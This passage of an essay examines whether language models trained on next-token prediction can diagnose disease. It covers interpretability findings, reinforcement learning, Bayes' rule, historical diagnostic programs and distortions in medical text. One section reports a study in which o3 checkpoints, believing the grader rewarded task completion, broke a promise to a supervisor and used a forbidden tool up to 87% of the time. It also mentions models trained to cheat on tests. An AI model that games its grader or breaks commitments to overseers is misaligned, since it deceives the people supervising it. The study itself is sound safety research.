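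This is strong evidence that a language model can do more than string together words that tend to co-occur, but much weaker evidence about diagnosis in general. Lindsey and colleagues call the case a textbook one and warn that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

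In another of their cases, the evidence was less clear. A 45-year-old man had a month of worsening fatigue and breathlessness, with ankles that swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help to separate heart failure from an acute coronary syndrome. The swelling and breathlessness had activated the features for heart failure, as they should. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from any of his symptoms. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or had reached a sensible question by a looser association, and a doctor could not tell from the question alone.

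Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the study can't show how much of this machinery came from prediction alone. It also can't show that other models work the same way. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* covers five models in less detail. It maps roughly where they hold information about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs, partly by removing layers and observing the effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, the first half of the layers does most of the medical processing. Such maps show roughly where a model holds medical knowledge, but not whether it uses that knowledge well.

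*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) organises findings like these into three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and a list of typical findings. State-of-the-world understanding also requires connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes, such as a patient's potassium level falling after a new drug. Principled understanding requires the model to have a rule that accounts for many facts at once.

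Their evidence for the highest level includes "grokking", which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. The model had seemed only to memorise its examples, but much later in the run it abruptly began to solve new ones, and its internal workings became simpler. Researchers have studied grokking mostly in small networks on tasks such as arithmetic, where a short, exact rule exists, and few things in medicine follow such a rule.

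Beckmann and Queloz stress that these higher mechanisms operate alongside memorised fragments and rough rules of thumb in the same model, rather than replacing them. This fits the contrast between the pregnant woman and the man with swollen ankles. A model may apply a principle to one patient and a loose association to the next, so there is no single answer to whether it understands medicine.

### Knowledge that the next word doesn't need

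A patient's penicillin allergy may appear at the top of a long note and matter only at the prescription, hundreds of words later. If training improved only the prediction of the very next token, it would do little to make a model record the allergy in a useful form. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why models record such things anyway.

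When a transformer predicts a word, it can use what it computed at earlier words. If a medical note mentions an allergy before a prescription, an error in predicting the prescription during training therefore also changes the parameters that processed the allergy, so that the information will be ready next time. Rofin and colleagues call this pre-caching. A transformer also uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so a calculation that helps in one place also runs in places where it has no immediate use.

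To see what pre-caching contributes, researchers trained tiny models on simple children's stories and blocked pre-caching in some of them. The average loss was 3.29 with the block and 2.53 without it. Both kinds of model learned parts of speech and sentence structure about equally well, which suggests that pre-caching is needed to predict a story well but not to learn simple grammar.

Earlier researchers had shown that a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello builds an internal picture of the board, although it is never shown one. Others had found this picture fragile. Rofin and colleagues found that such a model tracked squares less accurately if they didn't affect which moves were legal next. It represented the relevant squares better because learning to predict the next move directly trained it to track them.

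If medical text works the same way, a model would most accurately track the facts that change what doctors usually write next. It could be less accurate about a detail that seldom changes the wording, even if that detail determines whether a treatment is safe. Othello has exact rules and is much simpler than medicine, so results from it can't be used to estimate error rates in hospitals, but they suggest testing models on cases where safety depends on such a detail.

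The evidence that models plan ahead is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" active before it began the second line of a couplet, and that changing these candidates changed how the line ended. They saw this in about half the poems they examined. Rofin and colleagues studied ordinary text in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the features most useful for predicting later words were mainly those that also helped predict the next word. They conclude that apparent foresight usually arises because neighbouring words depend on similar information. Both findings can be true, because writing a rhyme requires thinking ahead to the end of the line and most prose doesn't. Neither study tested whether a model plans a sequence of medical tests.

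### From prediction to reward

Post-training usually starts with example answers. People, or sometimes other models, write helpful replies to sample questions, and developers train the base model to predict those replies, using the same next-token loss they used earlier on internet text.

Training on human ratings gives the model a different objective. The model writes two replies to the same question and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to estimate which replies people will prefer. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Training a system with scores on its own output is called reinforcement learning.

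Developers don't need a rater when a computer can check the answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at calculating a drug dose and two are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. Each weight is the distance between the attempt's reward and the average. After many rounds, approaches that tend to produce correct answers become common, even if nobody wrote them down for the model to copy.

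The two objectives look like this:

Pretraining: make −log P(text that people wrote) as small as possible

Reinforcement learning: make the average reward of the model's own answers as large as possible

*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 probably gained its ability by maximising reward in this way, "rather than solely minimising prediction errors."

Garrin McGoldrick, in an article quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), illustrates the difference with two chess programs. One is trained on grandmasters' games and plays the move a grandmaster would most likely make. The other, trained partly on games it generated itself, plays the move that gives it the best chance of winning. Both produce a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor. The first would copy a mistake that grandmasters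 commonly make, while the second would learn to avoid it if it led to losses.

The comparison explains why a post-trained model might give the correct diagnosis where a base model would predict the tired doctor's "muscle strain". But chess has an exact definition of winning, and the result is known when the game ends. In medicine, a patient may recover or get worse months later, in another hospital, and the people training the model seldom learn the result. They have to reward something easier to measure, such as agreement with an exam key or a high rating from a doctor who has read the answer. The model learns to give the kind of answers that earned reward, and these are better only to the extent that the reward tracked what patients need. Training for reward instead of prediction can also make the model less well calibrated.

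Reinforcement learning seldom erases what prediction built. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, partly to keep its language fluent. In the standard version, the ideal result of the training has a simple form:

new P(answer) is proportional to old P(answer) × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the formula multiplies the correct answer's old probability by about 7.4, then scales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A correct answer that started at 50% rises to 88%, but one that started at 5% rises only to 28%, although both earned the same reward. With a weaker penalty (β at 0.2), they rise to 99% and 89%, so the gap narrows but doesn't close. Actual training doesn't reach this ideal, and some developers drop the penalty, but the formula shows how a preference for familiar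 text could remain after the training objective changes.

### Traces of the original objective

Tests on real models show a similar pattern. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason, but the model still did much better on the cipher task when the answer was a likely sentence.

McCoy and colleagues also found that o1-preview tended to use more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens it used. In one task, the model had to form acronyms from a list of words. It scored 100% when it had to use each word's first letter, as people normally do, and 99.9% when it had to use the second letter. The second-letter version took far more tokens, a difference that the scores alone would not have shown.

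McCoy and colleagues suggest two places where the bias could enter. Each step of the reasoning is itself generated text, so it may drift towards common phrasing. The model may also favour a line of reasoning because it ends in a plausible-sounding answer. The second would be more worrying in diagnosis, because a model could work through the evidence for a rare disease and then answer with the familiar one. They tested ciphers and word lists, so this remains a hypothesis about medicine. They propose handing some steps to components that don't involve probability, such as ordinary computer code. This would suit a dose calculation better than a judgement about an ambiguous symptom.

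### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward and supplying that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical example of the general problem, in which a program that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

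Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. To separate the two explanations, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run and trained two copies of each on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

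Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed would earn reward than the earlier version's did.

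A second set of experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set any two of those three against each other, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models were simply better at absorbing documents.

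The evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the increase was clear on some and doubtful on others. Still, Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one, swapping the grader's preference changed the model's choice of programming style by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. In the other, the effect rose from 2 points to 15.

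None of these experiments involved medical questions, but developers also use graders to train and test medical answers. Suppose a grader gives credit for listing warning signs and advising the patient to see a doctor. A model that optimizes only for the score would include both in every answer, and a careful model would also include them whenever the patient needed them. Testers can tell the two models apart only with cases where the highest-scoring answer isn't the best one for the patient.

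## The reply that diagnosis is itself conditional prediction

One reply is that language models are indeed predictors, but that this doesn't disqualify them, since doctors make predictions too.

In *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?*, the physician and historian Adam Rodman (2024) asks how a system that predicts the next word could diagnose better than people. He answers that the way models predict text is "remarkably similar" to how physicians make decisions. Doctors store what they know about diseases in groupings called scripts. Sudden breathlessness brings to mind a pulmonary embolism or a massive heart attack, while breathlessness that worsens over months brings to mind heart failure or disease of the lung tissue. Rodman thinks these scripts resemble the associations between tokens in a language model.

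He also lists reasons for doubt. Models have no experience of the real world, they invent facts, and they carry racial and gender biases from their training text. Some doctors he respects think he is deluding himself about a stochastic parrot.

Rodman's argument depends on doctors and models working in similar ways, which is hard to establish. A stronger version compares only the tasks:

1. A differential diagnosis ranks conditions by P(disease | findings), the probability of each disease given the patient's findings.
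2. A language model computes what is likely given a context.
3. Medical text carries the regularities that link findings to diseases.
4. Therefore, a language model that reads a patient's findings performs the right kind of operation for diagnosis.

This version could be correct even if doctors and models work in entirely different ways, just as a hand on the forehead and a thermometer both estimate a patient's temperature. Rodman's own essay reports that calculating probabilities is only a small part of how doctors reach a diagnosis. For example, emergency doctors are less likely to test for a clot in the lungs if the notes mention a history of heart failure. This version avoids that difficulty because the first premise describes what a good differential gets right, however the doctor arrives at it.

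### Bayes' rule and a worked case

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first premise refers to:

P(disease | findings) = P(findings | disease) × P(disease) / P(findings)

P(disease) is the base rate, and P(findings | disease) is how often patients with the disease have these findings. P(findings) is how often the findings occur across all patients, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

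Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic with the same complaint, and each has one of three diseases. The doctor then checks for a particular finding, such as a rash:

| Disease | Base rate | Share of its patients with the finding | Patients with the finding | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.21 |

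Of the 215 patients with the finding, 100 have disease B, so the probability of B given the finding is 100/215, or about 0.47. Disease A was clearly the most likely before the examination and is now second. Disease C is still the least likely because so few patients have it, even though nine in ten patients with C have the finding. A doctor who considered only how often each disease produces the finding would rank C first.

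The probabilities depend on the base rates just as much as on the finding. If a specialist hospital saw the same three diseases with base rates of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the same finding would give probabilities of about 0.13, 0.27 and 0.60, and C would be the most likely.

A language model could learn these numbers without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose its training text included a note on every patient in the clinic, each ending with the correct diagnosis. Of the 215 notes that mention the finding, 70 would end with A, 100 with B and 45 with C. As with the bat farmers' fevers, using the finding would lower the model's loss. The loss on the final word of those notes would be lowest if the model gave A a probability of 0.33, B 0.47 and C 0.21, so pretraining would push it towards the answer that Bayes' rule gives. Real medical text is far less complete and accurate, and this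 example doesn't show whether a model's word probabilities follow disease probabilities in practice.

### Statistical prediction before language models

The idea that a formula could make some of an expert's predictions is about a century old. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules predict better when both have the same information. The predictions he considered included whether a prisoner would reoffend after release and whether a depressed patient would attempt suicide if not admitted to hospital.

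The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether they had held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists. For men classed as likely to break parole, the method was right 51% of the time, and the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time. For men classed as unlikely to break parole, the figures were 86% for the method and 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists.

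Later research mostly supports Meehl. Recht cites a review from 2000 of 136 comparisons between mechanical rules and experts. The rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how researchers keep score. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 70 have one disease while 30 have another. A rule that always names the more common disease will be right 70 times. If a doctor has no further clue about who has which, and names the common disease for 70 patients and the other for 30, she will be right about 58 times. When the score is an average over many cases, the best prediction for each patient depends only on the probability of the outcome given the record. The doctor can beat the rule only by noticing something the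 record leaves out.

This strongly supports the first premise, at least where average accuracy is the goal, but it is weaker support for language models. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. The statistical rules also came from records of what had happened to real people. A language model that suggests diagnoses for a puzzling patient is answering an open-ended question, and it learned mainly from text, so the rules' good record doesn't automatically apply to it.

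### From punch cards to appendicitis

Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, brought probability, symbolic logic and value theory (how to weigh outcomes) into the study of how physicians reason. Rodman describes the system they had in mind, in which patients would enter their history on punch cards and a computer would print a list of diagnoses in order of probability, then revise it as test results came in. This list would be a differential diagnosis as the first premise defines it.

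Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds built a program of this kind for sudden abdominal pain. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that it used Bayes' rule and data from real patients to calculate the probabilities of seven conditions, including "nonspecific" pain, which has no apparent cause. In 1971, the team ran the program on 304 patients without showing its output to the surgeons treating them. Its top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor on each case. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who turned out to have nonspecific pain, while the program made that mistake with six.

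The program was less accurate outside Leeds. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, compared the periods before and after the program's introduction at eight hospitals or centres, covering 16,737 patients. The program's top diagnosis was right in only 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. After its introduction, though, the accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

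More than half of the doctors' improvement came with a standard form for recording symptoms, rather than with Bayes' rule. The form made doctors ask every patient the same questions. Doctors who had only the form improved from 45.7% to 56.7% accuracy, and those who also had the computer reached 64.8%. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that other changes in the hospitals contributed to the gain.

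The CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, later worked with an Edinburgh hospital to compare several programs on data from 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. A simple version of Bayes' rule was right 74% of the time, against 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. Two other programs were right 64% and 65% of the time.

Despite these results, few doctors used the Leeds program regularly. Hasman says it took a doctor five minutes per patient, far too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. It also worked less well when the developers tried to extend it to other problems, such as gynaecological disorders. Language models remove some of these obstacles, because they accept ordinary notes and cover every specialty. But the Leeds team could trace each probability back to a count of patients, and nobody can do that with a language model.

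### Doctors who reason from mechanisms

One objection to the first premise is that doctors reason about how the body works instead of consulting frequencies. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, explain that a doctor's script for an illness includes how the disease disturbs the body (its pathophysiology), as well as its typical findings and risk factors. If Rodman's comparison covers only the associations within a script, it leaves out the part that explains why the findings occur together.

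However, reasoning from a mechanism is one way to estimate a conditional probability. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys becomes drowsy after starting a drug that the kidneys normally clear. The doctor may never have seen this combination, but knows that the drug will build up in the patient's blood, so a side effect becomes a more likely explanation for the drowsiness. The doctor has used the mechanism to estimate a probability that no table of past patients contains. The doctor may also be able to use it to predict what would happen if the patient stopped the drug, but that is a different question from which diagnosis is most likely.

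Counting can also correct a mistaken belief about a treatment. Doctors in 1820s Paris were so confident that bloodletting helped their patients that nobody had checked. Rodman describes how the physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients who were bled early with those who were bled later, and found that the early group died at a far higher rate. The comparison was not conclusive, because doctors may have bled the sickest patients first.

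The objection therefore doesn't refute the first premise, but it gives a reason to worry about the third. Text may contain plenty of information about which findings usually accompany a disease, but a model that learned only those links would fail on combinations of findings that weren't in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some medical concepts internally, though the evidence comes from a small number of textbook cases.

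Moëll and colleagues examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, on 100 medical exam questions. It answered 93 correctly, and a clinician reviewed the other seven. In one, the model recognised an enzyme from its description but got its maximum reaction rate wrong. In another, it recognised that a clot was blocking the blood supply to a leg, but chose surgery and skipped the drug that should have come first. The model's written steps mention mechanisms, as a doctor's would, but they may not reflect how it reached its answers. Moëll and colleagues also pair theories of clinical reasoning with features of language models, such as slow, analytical thinking with step-by-step output. These are loose analogies, and 100 multiple-choice questions can't test whether the underlying processes match.

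### Population statistics and the individual patient

A much older objection is that frequencies in a population give no information about an individual patient. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1942 considered a delinquent from a broken home. Allport argued that even if 80% of such delinquents reoffend, this one doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending, because causes in his own life make it either certain that he will or certain that he won't.

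The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were unique in this way, doctors would have no basis for choosing treatments either, since they rely on what happened to earlier patients. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and colleagues argued that if group frequencies didn't apply to individuals, a person forced to play Russian roulette would have no reason to prefer a gun with one bullet to a gun with five.

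Allport was right that the facts about a patient may already be settled. In the Merck Manual's running case, the man with chest pain either had a pulmonary embolism or didn't. The probability of an embolism still rose as the results came in, because it described what the doctor could conclude from the evidence so far. A doctor has to act on that evidence before all the causes are known.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, make a modern form of the objection. They imagine a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, flagging 95% of patients who have it and clearing 90% of those who don't. When it flags a patient, they argue, the doctor can't tell from these figures whether that patient has pneumonia. They accept that a model can give a probability for a particular patient, but say it can't provide the "categorical certainty"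 that diagnostic decisions require.

The two accuracy figures become much more informative when the doctor combines them with a pre-test probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia after a positive result is about 80% if the pre-test probability was 30%, but only about 16% if it was 2%. Neither probability amounts to certainty, but doctors routinely treat patients whose diagnosis is only very likely, so lack of certainty can't be a defect specific to AI.

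The harder problem is choosing which group to compare the patient with. A 50-year-old man who smokes and has chest pain belongs among all adults with chest pain, among male smokers with chest pain, and in many narrower groups. The probability of a heart attack differs between these groups. Narrower groups resemble the patient more closely, but they soon contain too few people for a reliable estimate. If only five past patients match on every detail and one had a heart attack, the estimate is 20%, and a single different outcome would have made it 0% or 40%.

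A poor choice of group can cause serious errors. For example, Toma and Yusupov write that X-ray programs trained on patients of mixed ages can fail badly on children's wrists, because children's bones still have growth plates. Hasman writes of the Leeds program that base rates also depend on which patients family doctors refer to a hospital.

Meehl had a well-known example of a detail that changes which group a prediction should be based on. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An expert who knows about the leg will lower the estimate to almost zero, while a table of past Fridays will still give 90%. The expert is still making a conditional prediction, P(cinema | Friday and broken leg), which the table can't provide because it has no column for broken legs. Language models have an advantage over the older programs here, since a user can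 type in any detail, even one that no developer thought of.

This flexibility also means that the comparison group depends largely on which details the user provides. If a doctor leaves out that a feverish patient has just returned from a malarial region, the model's answer will be about feverish patients in general. If a detail is very rare, the model has to generalise from patients who resemble this one in other ways, and the user usually can't tell from the answer which patients those were.

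### Prediction and judgment

Even perfect probabilities don't determine what a doctor should do. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) describes recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. It defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, so identifying a disease that a patient already has counts as a prediction. It defines judgment as working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation, and it assumes that only people can do this.

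Their medical example is a scan that shows a mass in a patient's liver. A program gives a 66.6% chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant, and a 0.1% chance that it isn't real. The doctor still has to decide whether to take a tissue sample. If the harm of the procedure counts as 1 and the harm of missing a cancer counts as 10, doing nothing has an expected harm of about 3.3, so the procedure is the better choice. For a frail patient with the same probabilities who bleeds easily, the harm of the procedure might be 5, and waiting would be better.

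Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, add that the relevant values belong to the patient, who may not have worked them out yet. Shopping websites can recommend what similar customers liked, but that method assumes those customers chose well. A program that imitates expert advice imposes the experts' preferences on patients who may want something else.

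Both papers predate the spread of AI assistants, and the division of labour they describe is less tidy now. A radiology program that reports three percentages clearly leaves the decision open. But a language model may recommend the tissue sample in the same paragraph as the diagnosis, so its answer already includes a judgment about how much each outcome matters. Unless the patient has said what they care about, that judgment can only have come from the model's training.

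### What the reply establishes

If its premises are true, the reply defeats one claim in the objection, that being a predictor makes a system unfit for diagnosis. A predictor that always gave the correct P(disease | findings) would rank the possible diseases as well as the evidence allowed. Critics would then need another reason to distrust language models.

But the right kind of operation can still be performed badly. Suppose someone applies Bayes' rule to the clinic's three diseases but believes that 40% of patients with disease A have the finding, when the true share is 10%. The rule then gives A a probability of 0.66, B 0.24 and C 0.11. The arithmetic is correct, but the wrong figure has moved B, the most likely disease, to second place.

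Collecting data on thousands of cases was slow, so the Leeds researchers tried asking clinicians to estimate how often each finding occurred in each disease. Hasman reports that the same program, with the same rule, did significantly worse with these estimates than with the patient data. A language model gets its probabilities from text, much of it written by people whose impressions of these frequencies may be no better than the clinicians' estimates.

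## The probability of words and the probability of disease

The reply from diagnosis needs medical text to carry the regularities that link findings to diseases. Up to a point it plainly does, or nobody could learn medicine from books. But a model in pretraining learns how likely a writer is to put down a diagnosis, while a doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to have it:

P(the next words are "pulmonary embolism" | text so far)

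P(the patient has a pulmonary embolism | findings)

The probability of words and the probability of disease would be equal if writers covered a representative sample of patients, used one name for each disease and never recorded a wrong diagnosis. Medical writing does not fully meet any of these conditions.

### Rare diseases in print

Doctors seldom publish reports about ordinary chest infections. They write up patients who surprised them or who make a good lesson for students, so rare diseases are far more common in published cases than in daily practice. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 360 radiology cases from a public teaching collection with 360 from the daily work of a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the hospital cases. Part of the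 gap may come from definitions, because the researchers used an American catalogue of rare diseases for the teaching cases and a Chinese one for the hospital cases.

The clinic with three diseases shows what this can do to a diagnosis. Imagine that a model learned its base rates from a pile of case reports, in which disease C is a favourite subject because it is unusual. All the numbers are invented:

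| Disease | Share of its patients with the finding | Base rate in the clinic | Probability given the finding | Share of the case reports | Probability given the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Of 1,000 such reports, 495 mention the finding, and 360 of those are about C. The ranking is therefore C, B, A in the reports, whereas it was B, A, C in the clinic. The model has correctly learned how often each disease produces the finding and has correctly applied Bayes' rule. A doctor who followed it and treated every patient with the finding for disease C would still be wrong about 79% of the time.

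A language model can learn that a disease is rare even if many case reports describe it, because textbooks and guidelines state base rates outright. A good predictor also uses clues about what kind of text it is reading. A hurried note full of abbreviations probably comes from a clinic, where common diseases are the better guess, while a polished paragraph that opens with "we present the case of" probably ends with an unusual diagnosis. A doctor who types a careful, complete summary may therefore get an answer that reflects how often diseases appear in journals rather than in clinics.

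Wu and colleagues' results fit that possibility. On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models they tested, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones. On the hospital's cases, seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases when given only the patient's history. However, the teaching collection is public, so the models may have been trained on some of those cases.

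Other researchers have found that language models do worse on rare diseases. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a system that joins a language model to a separate program for Bayes' rule, and tests it on 49 diseases sorted into three groups by how common they are. The combined system did about equally well on all three groups, while a language model alone did much worse on the rarest group, even though it also declined to answer more often there. The paper attributes this drop to how often diseases appear in medical text. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* reports a similar drop for four models, but it compared only one common disease with one rare disease, so it can't separate the effect of how often people write about a disease from the effect of how hard it is to recognise.

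A rare disease can be over-represented in text and still be hard for models. Its share of the medical literature can be ten times its share of patients in the clinic, even if only a few pages have been written about it. A model could then overestimate how common the disease is and have little information about how it presents.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models do better on medical jargon that is frequent in large pretraining collections, but that many terms doctors use constantly in their notes rarely appear there. They also found a fair number of documents in these collections that support disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat.

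### One disease, several names

A model spreads its probability over strings of text, and a disease usually has more than one name. Suppose that after a description of chest pain, a model assigns a probability of 0.22 to "heart attack", 0.20 to "myocardial infarction", 0.13 to "MI", and 0.30 to "pericarditis", an inflammation around the heart. Greedy selection would pick "pericarditis", even though the probabilities of the three names for a heart attack add up to 0.55.

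The remedy is to add up the probabilities of each disease's names before comparing diseases, but someone has to decide which names belong together. "Acute coronary syndrome" covers more than heart attacks, so it is neither a synonym for "heart attack" nor a competing diagnosis. Researchers face the same question when they mark a model's answers. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) describes a test that accepted a broader or narrower version of the correct disease and used another language model to judge what matched. A stricter test would have given the same models lower scores.

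### Wrong diagnoses and missing patients

Hospital notes avoid some of the distortion in case reports, because doctors write notes about everyone they see. But a note records the doctor's diagnosis, which may be wrong, like the tired doctor's "muscle strain". If doctors write "muscle strain" for 30 of every 100 patients who have a blood clot, training a model on a million more of their notes will bring its estimate of the chance of a clot for these patients closer to 70%, not to 100%.

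Mistakes in medical notes are common. *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2026), a preprint that argues against using language models for diagnosis, cites a survey in which one in five patients who read their own notes found an error, and 40% of those patients considered it serious. Doctors also copy text from old notes into new ones and choose some wording for billing purposes.

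Medical records omit people who never see a doctor. Imagine 1,000 people with the same kind of headache, of whom 10 have a dangerous disease. Nine of those 10 go to a doctor, and so do 99 of the other 990. In the records, 9 of 108 patients have the disease, or about 8%, compared with 1% of everyone with the headache.

The correct figure depends on who is asking. For a doctor asking about patients who have come to the clinic, 8% is right, and a model trained on that clinic's records would have learned it. A person at home who types the same symptoms into a chatbot belongs to the larger group, for whom 8% is an alarming overestimate. The patients missing from the training data therefore matter more when the public uses these systems directly, or when a hospital uses a model trained on another country's patients.

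### How far word counts can go

Despite these distortions, text carries a good deal of diagnostic information. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how much of it a program could extract by counting alone. One of their exam questions describes a 35-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and muscle weakness that all get worse with exercise. The five options include myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles.

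A language model first picks out five findings from the question. The counting program then searches an enormous collection of text for the name of each possible disease, and counts how often each finding appears within 1,000 tokens of it. It gives each disease a score:

score = count(disease) × product of [count(disease near finding) / count(disease)]

This is Bayes' rule with word counts in place of patient counts, and it makes the simplifying assumption that the findings are independent of each other once the disease is known. The count of the disease's name stands in for the base rate. For the woman with the drooping eyelid, the correct diagnosis, myasthenia gravis, gets the highest score.

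Guessing would score 20% on 719 such questions with five options each. The program scored 46.7% using the text that the language model OLMo 7B was trained on, and OLMo scored 44.1%. Using a different collection of text, the program scored 44.5%, and LLaMA 65B, which Meta had trained on similar text, scored 47.0%.

Jia and colleagues' other results suggest that the models, unlike the program, were not just counting. The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, compared with the roughly 20.6% expected if their successes had been unrelated, so they were getting largely different questions right. When they agreed on an answer, it was correct 64.7% of the time, so agreement is a useful sign that an answer is right.

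These models are old and weak, and DeepSeek R1 did far better on the exam questions in Moëll and colleagues' test. So nearby words are informative enough to get almost half of these questions right, and later models have learned something from text that counts of nearby words don't capture. An exam question also supplies five possible answers and a tidy set of findings, which patients don't.

### Testing the probabilities on hospital patients

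If word probabilities were disease probabilities, a doctor could read a patient's risk directly from the model's next-token probabilities. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using the records of 660 patients at an American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

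The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and blood results into a long sentence. They then asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether the patient had each condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two letters.

The letters did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.499 (0.5 is chance). Every patient got a probability between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the condition. That is too low for sepsis in this group and three times too high for heart failure, and because it hardly varied, it couldn't help a doctor pick out the sick patients. Asking the models to state a percentage in words worked no better.

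A standard machine-learning classifier trained on the same measurements did better than the language models on all three conditions. But it had the advantage of learning from patients at the same hospital and their diagnoses, while the language models were given no examples. The comparison shows that the measurements contained useful information, but not how well a language model would do after similar training.

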